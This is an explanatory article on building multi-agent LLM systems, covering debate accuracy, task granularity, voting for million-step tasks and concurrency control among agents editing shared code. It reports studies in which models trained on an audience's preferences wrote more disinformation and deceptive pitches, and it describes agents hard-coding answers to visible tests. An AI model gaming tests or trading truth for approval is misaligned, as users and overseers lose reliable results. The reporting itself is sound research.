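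Choi and colleagues estimated how much accuracy is lost when agents abandon correct answers during a debate. They used a program with access to the right answers to stop agents from changing an answer once it was correct. In five-round debates with Qwen, this raised average accuracy from 71% to 83%, well above the accuracy of majority voting. A real system would need an executable test to do the same, and it could then apply that test to the agents' first answers and skip the debate. In a version that didn't use the right answers, agents kept any answer that matched the majority. Accuracy was then about 76%, roughly the same as voting.

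Debate also makes agreement less informative. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on academic questions, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. An operator who accepts every unanimous answer would therefore accept nearly seven times as many wrong ones after a debate.

### What happens when winning is rewarded

So far, the selector's choice has had no effect on the rival agents. If a developer trains them on the results the selector preferred, they learn to produce what it prefers, which may not be the same as doing the task well.

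El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by having Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, a model wrote two messages. A simulated audience of twenty personas, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. One method used only the winning messages and the reasoning that led to them. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of both messages. They compared the trained models with the originals on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

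The clearest result came from Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of contests against the original model's after training with text feedback. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. Harm increased on average in nine of the ten combinations of two models and five kinds of harm. El and Zou report that this happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

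In the sales results, deception rose much less than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased deception by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase was from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou ran this check three times, and in two of them the trained and original models had the same rate. For the elections, the abstract also combines results from different models.

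Disinformation in Llama's social media posts, however, fell from 7.8% to 5.5% after training with text feedback. When El and Zou replaced the personas with demographic profiles, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The main comparison is also with models that had no further training, so it doesn't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training on the model's own writing.

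People also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. A selector can share real customers' preferences and still reward false claims if the people choosing can't check them.

Three agents that compete once for the money module don't learn from the result, so El and Zou's findings don't apply to them directly. They can still adapt to the selector if they can see its criteria and try repeatedly. An agent that can read the hundred test sums could write code that returns the expected results for those sums and rounds everything else wrongly. The company can prevent this by hiding some of the tests from the agents and replacing any that leak.

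### Control over rivals

If each rival agent works in a private copy of the code, a fault in one copy can't reach the others, and the company can halt one agent without disturbing the rest. Deleting a copy also undoes everything its agent did in it. The selector's mistakes aren't contained in this way, because whatever it picks goes into the product.

The company should therefore test the selector before relying on it. It can prepare twenty versions of the money module with known faults, such as rounding the Kuwaiti dinar to two decimal places, and count how many the selector accepts. It should also give the selector some correct versions, since a selector that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

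The versions that lost are also worth keeping. When a customer reports a wrong total, an engineer can run all three versions on the same invoice. If a discarded version gives the right total, the selector needs work. If all three are wrong, a better selector wouldn't have helped, and the engineer should look at the specification or try a different model.

The engineer can also compare the versions before choosing one. If they give different totals for a refund in dinars, at least one is wrong, and a person can check the rule before any of the code goes into the product. That warning depends on the agents working separately, because three agents that discussed the refund first might all settle on the same wrong total.

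## Deciding how much each agent does

Each of the three rivals wrote a whole money module. The company could instead have used one agent to add amounts, one to round them and one to format them, or given a single agent the module and all eight parts of the product that use it. This choice is the system's granularity. It covers both how long an agent works before it hands over, which a designer can count in steps, and how much the agent may decide along the way, such as which tools to use, which files to change and what method to follow.

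The length of an agent's task and the freedom the agent has can vary separately. Converting two million old records by a fixed rule is a long task that leaves an agent almost no freedom. An agent that decides how the product should round a third of a dinar has a short task, but it is free to make a choice that the company may keep for years.

### What smaller agents gain and lose

Giving each agent less work keeps its context short. The model reads its whole context before each action, so if every step adds one unit of text, one agent taking a hundred steps reads 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 units. Ten agents taking ten steps each read 45 units apiece, or 450 in total. Each agent after the first also needs something from the one before it. If that is one unit, read at every step, the total rises to 540.

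Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, prove that splitting work never increases this kind of reading if the designer knows all the steps in advance and splits the work where a single dependency joins two parts. But when they tested three existing team designs with two models on four benchmarks, the teams read more text than a single agent in 22 of 24 comparisons. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) points out that a single agent can reuse the stored computation for text it has already read, so the amount of text read can overstate the computation that rereading takes.

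Small agents need fewer tools and permissions. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that too many tools make a single agent perform worse. Limiting permissions prevents some mistakes. For example, if the agent that rewrites the emails has no access to the payment processor, it can't refund a customer by accident. Smaller jobs may also suit cheaper models. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, a mixed team of 17 agents scored within 1.4 points of a strong team of five and cost 70% less.

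The main loss comes at the handoffs, where each agent passes on only part of what it learned. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that the meaning of messages can drift over several exchanges even when no single message contains an obvious error. In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (2026), each agent writes a detailed summary that code passes to later agents, so no model can reword it on the way, but anything the first agent left out is still missing.

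Each subtask also needs instructions. According to *APWA* (2026), a model can take seconds to describe one subtask. At five seconds each, a thousand subtasks would take 83 minutes. APWA uses templates to describe many similar subtasks at once, which would suit the old records better than the eight parts of the product.

Finally, when each agent does only a small part of the work, none is responsible for the whole. If one agent's invoice screen shows dinars with three decimal places and another agent's emails show them with two, each agent's tests may pass, and the mismatch may go unnoticed until a customer sees it.

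### When splitting improves the odds

Suppose a task has a hundred steps, an agent gets each one wrong 0.2% of the time, and any error ruins the result. A single agent succeeds with probability 0.998^100, or about 82%.

Suppose the same task is split into ten pieces of ten steps, and each handoff has a 1% chance of losing something essential. Each piece then succeeds with probability 0.998^10 × 0.99, or 0.970, and all ten succeed 74% of the time. The split lowers the success rate because the agents still have to do the same hundred steps, plus ten handoffs.

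Suppose a gate after each piece catches 80% of failures and allows one retry. Each piece's chance of success then rises from 0.970 to 0.993, by the formula for a pipeline stage, and all ten succeed 94% of the time. Splitting the work helps only because it lets the company check each piece.

| Arrangement | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|
| One agent, no gates | 82% |
| Ten agents, no gates | 74% |
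| Ten agents, a gate after each | 94% |
| One agent, a gate after every ten steps | 96% |

The last row is the right comparison for a split. If a program can run the same ten checks while one agent does all the work, the company gets the benefit of the gates without the handoffs. Even a single gate at the end would bring the lone agent to 94% if it also caught 80% of failures. But it may well catch fewer in a large result, and a rejection means repeating a hundred steps instead of ten.

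A fresh context might also make each agent more accurate. In this example, the error rate would have to fall from 0.2% to 0.1% per step just to make up for the handoffs.

### A million steps, one agent for each

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player must move one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so the twenty disks in the experiment required 1,048,575 moves.

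Each agent made one move. Its prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move hadn't moved the smallest disk, the agent had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that didn't move the smallest disk. The agent returned its move and the new position, which went into the next agent's prompt.

With a 1% error rate per move, such a run would normally fail after about a hundred moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled several answers for each move and accepted one only when it had k more votes than any other.

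To see how well this works, suppose there are two possible answers, and each vote is independently right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. It contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). Dividing the first by the second leaves (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever w is. The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of them must eventually win, so the chance of accepting the wrong answer is

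residual error = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

At p = 0.99, p/(1 − p) is 99, and each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times rarer.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong moves accepted | All 1,048,575 moves right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically never |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically never |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Because errors fall so quickly, k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. A much longer task therefore needs only a slightly larger lead, although each extra step still requires more model calls.

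Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. After testing it on a sample of moves, they calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success, which requires p to be above about 99.6%. The full run needed at least 3.1 million votes and finished without an error. Because this was a single run, it shows that the method can work at this scale but not how often it does.

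The system also threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long answers barely changed the average error rate because they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Voting also favours small pieces because two votes count as the same answer only if they match exactly. If each agent made a hundred moves instead of one, the same k at p = 0.99 would cost 2.7 times as much, since votes would often differ in at least one move. With a thousand moves per agent, it would cost about 23,000 times as much.

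### Why the puzzle flatters the method

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is already divided into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. The complete position fits into a few lines, so a handoff loses no information if the agent copies the position correctly. Each step has one correct move, so votes are easy to compare and the designer can measure p before the run. The company has none of these advantages with its refunds code, and would first have to work out what the steps are.

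Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on finding a suitable way to divide the task. In a preliminary test, they had agents divide the work themselves. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time. But multiplication has a familiar procedure, so dividing it into steps is very different from deciding how to divide a software change.

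The moves are also about equally hard. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that failures on a version of the puzzle fit an accumulation of small random errors, as the formula requires. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested one-step agents with voting on a puzzle whose moves are not equally hard. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The model o4-mini solved 76% of attempts with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although 13 pieces require only 195 moves.

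A few positions caused most of the failures. o4-mini was wrong on those moves more than half of the time, and voting then makes a wrong result more likely. If p is 0.4, the formula gives a 77% chance of accepting a wrong move with a lead of three and 98% with a lead of ten. One such move among a million easy ones can ruin the run, and it won't show up in an average error rate. Length mattered less than which positions came up. With a lead of three, GPT-5.2 solved every attempt with 14 pieces a side, none with 15 and 96% with 16.

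Something similar happened once in the million-step run, when move 10,241 needed 18 votes because the model sometimes misread which disk was on top of a peg and proposed an illegal move. The correct move eventually won, but the run would have stopped if the model had misread the peg more persistently.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by giving the model more to do when the votes on a move disagree. Their method has the model predict eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the previous one, and tallies the disputed move across these predictions. A wrong move can then lead to a contradiction that the model detects. This raised o4-mini's score from 0% to 76% with 13 pieces a side. Isolated steps still generally beat one long answer, so the best subtask was a little longer than one step.

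### Why better models can take longer pieces

Because errors compound over long tasks, a small improvement in a model can greatly increase the number of steps it can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, an agent can complete ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half of the time. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that number from 69 to 693.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model tested, fell below 50% accuracy within fifteen turns.

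The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the earlier conversation, models made more errors later, and larger models were no less affected. Removing the earlier turns helped, which is a good reason to give each agent a small share of the work when using models like these. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate after a conversation full of wrong totals, so they had less to gain from a fresh context.

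Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest list of numbers that each model could add up in one response at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. At that rate, a single agent would complete the hundred-step task 99% of the time. Ten agents with the same 1% handoff loss would complete it 90% of the time, or 98% with gates, so splitting would no longer help. Adding numbers is much easier than changing software, and these are models from 2025, but as models make fewer errors, handoffs cause a larger share of the failures.

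Newer models show a similar pattern on more realistic work. This is what Yuan and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Luna and at most four agents:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Three existing team designs | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo (a whole program from a description) | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
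| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

SAIGE, the paper's own method, lets one agent continue until it predicts that only one dependency joins the next part of the work to the rest, then starts another agent. It roughly matched the single agent on programming and did better on research and everyday tasks. The pattern was similar with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The strict rule is hard to apply to the currency change because the eight parts all depend on the money module and all meet again at the release, so no single link separates one part from the others. The company has to settle for dividing the work where little information needs to pass between parts.

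### One agent with many skills

A company may want specialist agents because each kind of work needs its own instructions. It could instead write those instructions as skills that a single agent selects as needed. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, converted three small teams into single agents this way, using GPT-4o mini. On average, the single agents used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts. Both versions scored 100% on programming, but Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax, not whether it worked.

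Li argues that a single agent can replace several if those agents can take turns, see the same history and run the same model. Pipelines and orchestrators with workers can meet these conditions. Agents that compete independently can't, because a shared history would show them one another's answers, and neither can agents that must keep information from each other.

A single agent also has to choose the right skill. In Li's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similar skills were the main problem. With 20 clearly different skills the models made no mistakes, but when ten of the 20 were near-copies of the others, accuracy fell by 18–30%. The company should therefore avoid having one skill called "reverse a payment" and another called "return a payment". Li's early results suggest that letting the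 agent choose a category first, then a skill within it, also helps. The models date from 2024, so the limit of 20 may be out of date.

*Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) compares a team of specialist agents with a single agent on essay grading. The team was better at identifying very weak essays, but the single agent did as well or better on average ones. The team needed four model calls per essay instead of one.

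Most such comparisons also change the agents' tools or information, which makes it hard to tell whether dividing the work caused any difference in results. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) kept both fixed. Its task was to determine how value added tax applies to a cross-border sale, which requires five decisions: what kind of product it is, which country's rules apply, the rate, any exemption, and whether the customer pays the tax directly. An orchestrator either gave all five decisions to one worker or divided them among several.

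One worker was right 72% of the time, five workers 77%, and both arrangements in between 83%. The lone worker's first mistake tended to be about the country, while the five narrow workers went wrong on the last decision, which depends on all the others. With only 40 cases, the lead of the in-between arrangements over five workers didn't meet the standard Santos had set in advance. A single agent without an orchestrator scored 6.5 points below the leading arrangement on the same token budget, but that difference could also be due to chance.

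Santos then put one false but correctly formatted record into the process. Every arrangement did worse, and the most divided ones declined most. When a worker instead timed out and had to restart, no arrangement did worse, and the lone worker scored 16 points higher than before, presumably because the restart gave it a second attempt. That gain was larger than the best split would have given it.

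### How much freedom to leave

Restricting an agent's choices can help or hurt on the same task, depending on how its work is scored. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, gave an agent a set of tools for estimating causes and effects from data, then added guidance on which steps to follow. With the guidance, the agent's score for choosing the right method rose by 19.6 points, but its score based on the size of the numerical error fell by 10.3 points.

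The company should therefore decide what it will judge before it restricts how the agent works. If tax law prescribes how to round an amount, the agent should have no choice. If the company only cares that the reports load quickly and show the right totals, it can leave the method open and test the result. Detailed restrictions also take work to write. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) favours workflows in which experts choose exactly what the model sees at each step. This lowers the cost, but the paper notes that these workflows don't transfer easily to other kinds of work.

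### Where to cut

A good place to split the work is where the company can check an agent's output without knowing how the agent produced it. The company can check the money module this way, using the hundred test sums. Moves in the Towers of Hanoi can be checked this way too. The validator in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) replays each move and rejects any that breaks the rules, however convincing the model's explanation is. It would have rejected the illegal votes on move 10,241, though it can't check whether a legal move follows the strategy.

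The same agent should usually learn how refunds work and write the new refunds code. If one agent did the learning and passed a summary to another, the only way to check the summary would be to read the old code again. The work can be split if the first agent produces something testable, such as a specification with worked examples.

The check has to cover the content as well as the format, or it will accept a false record like the one Santos used. Not every point where a check is possible needs a new agent. After the database change, for example, a program can confirm that every amount has a currency, and the same agent can then continue with the money module. A new agent makes sense if the next piece can run in parallel, if the current agent's context is nearly full, or if the work needs different permissions.

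For the rest of the currency change, this suggests using one agent for each part of the product and, as in the refunds pipeline, another for its tests. The company still needs to check that the parts agree, for example by making one refund in dinars and comparing the amounts on the invoice, in the email and in the report.

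## Letting agents work on the same files at the same time

Once the money module is ready, eight agents can start on the eight parts of the product at the same time. Each works from the version of the code it last read, while the other seven keep changing the code.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, point out that computer scientists already know this situation well from distributed systems, in which separate machines do one job together over a network. A team of agents shares four properties with these systems: each agent has only its own context, the agents coordinate through messages, they act simultaneously, and one can fail while the rest continue. If the tax agent stalls or wrongly reports that it has finished, the other seven carry on.

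The faults that engineers have found in shared data over several decades also occur among agents. The comparison isn't exact, because machines tend to fail in recognisable ways, such as crashing, while agents can produce wrong results that look right.

### Three faults in the currency change

A lost update happens when two agents start from the same version of a file and the later save erases the earlier one.

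| Time | Refunds agent | Payment page agent | What the payment processor file contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the file | | Version 1 |
| 10:02 | | Reads the file | Version 1 |
| 10:07 | Saves its change and passes its tests | | Version 1 with the refunds change |
| 10:09 | | Saves its own edited copy of version 1 | Version 1 with the payment page change |

The refunds change has gone, and the refunds agent has already reported success.

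An agent that relies on an outdated version of a file can cause errors even when no two agents change the same file. Suppose the money module stores every amount in hundredths, so the reports agent writes code that divides by 100. Meanwhile, another agent changes the module to store amounts in each currency's smallest unit, which for yen is one yen. The reports now show a bill for 1,000 yen as 10 yen, because the reports agent's code was correct only for the old version of the module.

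An agent can also begin a task before the work it depends on exists. If the data export agent starts before the money module is finished, it has to guess how the module will behave or write its own rounding code. The export may then round amounts differently from the invoices.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why such faults are more likely among agents than in ordinary software. A model may think for minutes between reading a file and changing it, but the change takes only milliseconds. Suppose each of the eight agents changes a shared file once every 20 minutes on average, at random times. While one agent thinks for five minutes, the other seven make an average of 7 × 5/20 = 1.75 changes. The chance of at least one change is 1 − e^(−1.75), or 83%. For a database operation that takes five milliseconds, the chance would be about 1 in 34,000.

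### Assigned tasks against tasks that agents choose

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured these faults in teams of one to five agents. The teams had three programming jobs: writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing simulated data, and writing code that draws a picture. Each job had twenty subtasks and came in three versions. In the most parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain and ten were independent, and in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another. The currency change, whose longest chain has five subtasks, falls between the parallel and mixed versions. Every team ran copies of a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

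In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. In the other, the agents chose their own subtasks while exchanging messages.

| Median | Assigned | Self-chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical team that chose its own work was slower than a single agent. Its members overwrote files that teammates were editing or had written in earlier rounds, and started writing functions before their prerequisites existed. These teams also sent more messages than teams with assigned work and had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens and sent messages but completed nothing. As they grew, they used more tokens but didn't get faster.

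Even when the work was assigned, some teams weren't worthwhile because Amdahl's law still limited the speedup. On the most serial jobs, teams with assigned work averaged 1.13 times the speed of one agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens.

The test failures include those that agents later repaired, so they measure wasted effort more than the quality of the finished code. The assigned teams also had an advantage that a real orchestrator wouldn't have, because the researchers knew every dependency beforehand and the agents spent no tokens on dividing the work.

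Teams whose agents chose their own subtasks coped better with stragglers, agents that take much longer than the rest. Suppose four agents share 16 one-hour subtasks, covering the eight parts of the product and their tests, and one agent takes twice as long as the others. If each agent is assigned four subtasks in advance, the job takes eight hours. If agents take the next subtask from a list whenever they are free, it takes five. Distributed systems often also give a late task to a second machine and use whichever result arrives first. The waits in the experiment lasted only seconds because the subtasks were small, so the benefit could be much larger on longer work.

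A company can get some of both advantages if code controls the list, as in Claude Code's agent teams. An idle agent can then take new work, but not too early. Two agents with legitimate tasks may still need the same file.

### Dividing the files

The simplest remedy is to assign each file to one agent, which alone may change it. The company could give the payment processor file to the payment page agent and have the refunds agent request any changes it needs. Neither can then erase the other's work. But the designer has to know beforehand which files each task will affect, and agents often discover this only as they work.

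Partitioning also controls only what agents write. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a fault between two agents that never wrote to the same object. The agents were managing a cluster, a group of machines that runs many small services. A bad update had left three services on a faulty image (the packaged program that a service runs). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" (a copy that would later take a small share of the traffic) for one of them.

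Agent A listed the services and found three to repair. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read the still-faulty image of the service it was copying, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary with that image. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repaired the three services on its list. It saw the canary in its final check but judged it outside its task. Both agents reported success, and the faulty canary was ready to receive customers at the next release.

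The fault could arise only because the two agents' steps interleaved. If agent A had finished before agent B started, the canary would have copied the repaired image. If agent B had gone first, agent A would have found the canary and repaired it along with the others.

### Giving each agent its own copy

A company can also give each agent a separate copy of the code and merge the copies later. Git, the most common version control system, compares the changed lines and reports a conflict if two agents changed the same ones, instead of keeping one version.

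Yang and colleagues cite a test of this approach in a system called CAID. Agents with separate copies and checks at the merge succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 55.5% for agents without separate copies and 57.2% for a single agent. Cho and Lee (2026) similarly found in *AgentRoom* that two uncoordinated agents in one workspace did worse than one agent (0.456 against 0.544). Some programmers still prefer a single folder. Peter Steinberger, a developer quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, runs three to eight agents at once, mostly in the same folder. He tried separate copies but returned to this setup because it was fastest. However, he watches his agents and can step in when two collide.

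*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that edited overlapping code in separate copies. In each of its 652 tasks, based on twelve open-source projects, two agents had to add different but compatible features to the same code. In 77.3% of tasks, the researchers' own solutions, written separately, conflicted. The agents could message each other at any time. A program then merged their changes, with help from a small model for trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation, and ran the tests for both features.

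Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. The single agent had the same two features to write, so harder coding doesn't explain the gap. In the October 2026 conference version, Khatua and colleagues add that the best models failed about half the time even when each agent was able to write its own feature when working alone.

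Khatua and colleagues increased the number of agents on 46 of the tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. If features work independently and at the same rate, 68.6% success for two implies about 83% for each one, 57% for three together and 47% for four. The actual results were well below that, so the agents seem to have interfered with each other more as their number grew, although 46 tasks is a small sample.

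Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly increase success. Khatua and colleagues explain that the messages helped agents agree on where to edit, but not on what to write. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, against 51.5% for the others, and those that named exact lines and files also did better. But two agents could divide the lines perfectly without discussing the values their code would pass to each other.

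The agents also failed to act on what they heard. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, and the other worked as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and its partner couldn't check because the code was in a separate copy. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, such as when an agent didn't answer a direct question. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) includes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that the merge would fail if they both added a shared section of code. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including the first agent's part.

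### Merging every edit immediately

Separate copies of a file diverge until someone merges them. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) avoids the wait for a merge by storing the document so that simultaneous edits combine automatically and every copy ends up identical, as in software that lets several people type in one document.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used this to let up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents write one file together. An outlining agent first wrote a skeleton with gaps marked as tasks. To claim a task, an agent wrote its name beside it, waited 50 milliseconds, and started only if its name was still there. If two agents claimed the same task, a fixed rule chose the same winner in every copy of the file.

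The claim can still fail for a short time. Pugachev gives the median delay before an update reaches the other agents as 50 milliseconds, and says that one in twenty takes 200 milliseconds or more. A rival claim could therefore arrive after the check, and two agents would start the same task. The copies would agree on a winner soon afterwards, but the loser would already be working. (Elsewhere the paper gives a delay below 10 milliseconds, which would make this rare.)

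In 600 trials on six small web applications, no merge failed. But Pugachev inspected 60 of the trials and estimated that 5–10% had conflicts of meaning, such as duplicate declarations or values of incompatible types. In these cases, every copy of the file was identical, but the code in it was inconsistent. The true rate is unclear because the paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5–10%.

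Parallel work was 13.1% slower than sequential work overall, ranging from 21.1% faster to 39.4% slower. Pugachev notes that parallel work was faster per character of code on five of the six tasks. But that measure favours longer programs, and on the complex tasks the parallel agents wrote 82–189% more code for the same assignment.

### Locks and optimistic control

A lock lets only one agent use a file at a time, while others that need it wait. This prevents lost updates. It also prevents outdated readings if each agent also locks what it reads and keeps every lock until it has finished. Database engineers call this stricter version two-phase locking.

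Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried a simpler kind of lock when it ran large teams of agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by its engineer Wilson Lin, describes agents of equal status that read a shared file, claimed a task and updated their progress. A lock on the file was meant to keep two agents from taking the same task, but agents held it too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three.

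If each agent holds the lock for a share f of its working time, the team can do at most 1/f times the work of one agent. The team was limited to the work of two or three agents, so each agent must have held the lock for between a third and a half of its working time, assuming the lock was the only bottleneck. Claiming a task should take a few seconds, so the fault was largely in how the agents used the lock. A designer can instead have code take the lock, make the claim and release the lock, without involving the model.

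Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control, in which agents read freely and the system rejects a write if the data has changed since the agent last read it. No agent has to wait, but an agent whose write is rejected must redo some or all of its work. If each attempt has a chance c of a conflict, the agent needs 1/(1 − c) attempts on average. It needs 1.05 attempts when c is 5%, and nearly six when c is 83%, as in the earlier example of five minutes' thought. An agent that rereads the file just before it saves, and applies only a small edit, is much less likely to meet a conflict.

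Optimistic control was simpler and more robust, according to Lin, but Cursor's agents made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems, because no agent was responsible for them. Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start other planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it held up the others and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

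With this design, hundreds of workers sent changes to a single branch with few conflicts, and wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. Willison reports that the project's automatic checks were failing when Cursor announced it, and that the code had no build instructions. After Cursor added them, he got the browser running, and it displayed pages mostly correctly, with obvious glitches. Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor expected imperfections and never meant the browser for outside use.

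Lin's account doesn't isolate the effect of each change. Cursor also rewrote its prompts, which Lin considers more important than the models or the surrounding software. The planners may have helped by making specific agents responsible for the hard tasks and by keeping the workers' tasks separate enough that optimistic control rarely had to reject anything.

### Notifying an agent instead of stopping it

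Lyu and colleagues wanted agents to run in parallel while keeping a property that database theory calls serialisability. A run is serialisable if its outcome matches what the same agents would have produced by working one after another, in some order. The run with the faulty canary isn't serialisable, because neither order would have produced that canary.

Two-phase locking and optimistic control can both guarantee serialisability, but they were designed for operations that last milliseconds. Agents also read far more than they change, so they lock or depend on many objects that have little to do with their task. Optimistic control normally keeps a program's changes private until the program finishes, which isn't possible when an agent has to repair a running service and see whether the repair worked.

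CoAgent relies on the agent's ability to judge whether a change matters to it. The method has five steps:

1. The system gives the agents an order before they start, such as A before B.
2. Every action goes through a tool that declares what it reads and changes, and most tools that change something also have a way to undo it.
3. Changes take effect immediately. When an agent reads something, the system returns the value that fits the agent's place in the order, as far as that value exists yet.
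4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether its work is affected and repairs only that part.
5. If two changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes and reapplies them where necessary.

Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because two agents that notified each other could keep adjusting to each other's changes forever. The system holds actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment, until all the earlier agents have finished.

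In the canary example, the system told agent B that agent A had repaired the image. Agent B corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after the repair, and kept the rest of its work. Lyu and colleagues compared this method with others on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials each, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Method | Average speed compared with taking turns | Time in the canary example | Canary |
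|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1.00 | 50.2 seconds | Correct |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | Faulty |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Correct |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Correct |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locking often led to deadlock, in which each agent waits for something the other has locked. One of them then had to start again. Optimistic control used 83% more tokens than having agents take turns, because of the work it threw away, while CoAgent used 15% more.

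Lyu and colleagues chose the ten pairs to make the agents conflict, so the results don't show how often agents conflict in ordinary work. Where conflicts are rare, plain optimistic control would waste much less. The method also depends on complete and accurate declarations of what each tool reads and changes. The paper's other main result, an increase from 45 to 63 solved tasks out of 71, came from giving an agent ready-made tools and isn't evidence about conflicts.

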